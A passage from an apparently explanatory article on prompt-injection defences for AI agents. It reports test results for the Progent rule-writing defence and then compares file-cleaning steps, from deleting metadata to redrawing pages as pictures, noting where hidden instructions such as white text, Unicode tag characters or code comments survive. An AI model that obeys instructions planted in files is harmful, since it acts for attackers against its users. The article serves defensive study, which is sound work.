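| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

(The columns for completed tasks come from runs under the standard attack.)

The results behind these averages varied widely between applications. In banking, Progent blocked nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the email and calendar application, no attack worked even without Progent, so adding it only halved the agent's usefulness. The researchers checked one of these cases and found that the model had received the planted instruction but answered only the user's question about appointments.

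In the messaging application, successful attacks fell sharply, but completed tasks also fell by more than half. Some of the drop in attacks may have come from the agent failing more often at everything, including the attackers' instructions. Protected runs needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task because the model kept writing and updating rules.

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that rewording it to persuade the LLM that writes the rules also made it less persuasive to the agent. In banking it did slightly better, rising from 1.9% to 3.7%. They dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, but by their own figures it is slightly larger. Three runs on eight tasks are too few to tell whether the increase is real.

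These results suggest that fixed rules are harder to defeat than detectors, but they are far from proving it. A stronger model might write better rules and lose fewer tasks, but it might also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, though they are open about the test's limits. They didn't try an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed.

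### Cleaning the file first

File cleaning removes places where an instruction could be hidden, without checking whether the file contains one. Its effectiveness depends on what the software deletes.

| Cleaning step | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete metadata | Instructions in fields such as title, author and keywords | All text in the document itself, including white text |
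| Delete annotations and switched-off layers | Instructions stored in those objects | White, tiny or covered text elsewhere |
| Delete invisible characters | Messages spelled out in Unicode tag characters | Ordinary letters of any colour or size |
| Redraw each page as a picture | The original text, metadata, scripts, off-page text and altered font tables | Everything that appears in the picture |

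Redrawing is the most thorough method. The software renders every page as a picture and builds a new file from the pictures alone. The model then reads the pictures, or an OCR program turns them back into text. White letters on a white background disappear because they leave no mark. Altered fonts also stop working because only the displayed shapes remain.

The method works only if the model never receives the original text. Gemini 3's web chat apparently received it in Liu and Ming's test with a 120-page file. A company that cleans files itself should therefore send only the pictures, or OCR text from them, and check that long files go through the same process.

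An instruction can also survive in the picture. Software may be able to read tiny print or letters almost the same colour as the page, as Murray found with an OCR program. Turning near-white areas white would remove some of this text but could also remove a pale stamp or signature. A sentence inside a photograph, logo or screenshot survives too, because it was already part of a picture.

Redrawing a file also makes it less useful to people. They can no longer follow links, fill in forms or select text, and blind readers lose the descriptions their software reads aloud. OCR may misread a digit in an invoice. A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping the original for its staff and giving the cleaned copy to the model, though errors in the copy could still mislead the model.

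Cleaning can be more precise with program code, because programming languages have rules for marking comments that let software identify them exactly. Deleting comments normally doesn't change what the program does. Cloudflare recommends deleting them before an AI reviewer examines a script, which would have removed all the notices in its experiment. Deleting comments wouldn't have helped with Skynet, whose message was stored as data inside the program.

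A quotation or a CV has no comments to delete, and the model has to read its ordinary sentences. If the unknown supplier put the request for the contract in black type on page nine, every cleaning step in the table would leave it there. The manager could see it too, but probably gave the file to the assistant to avoid reading every page.
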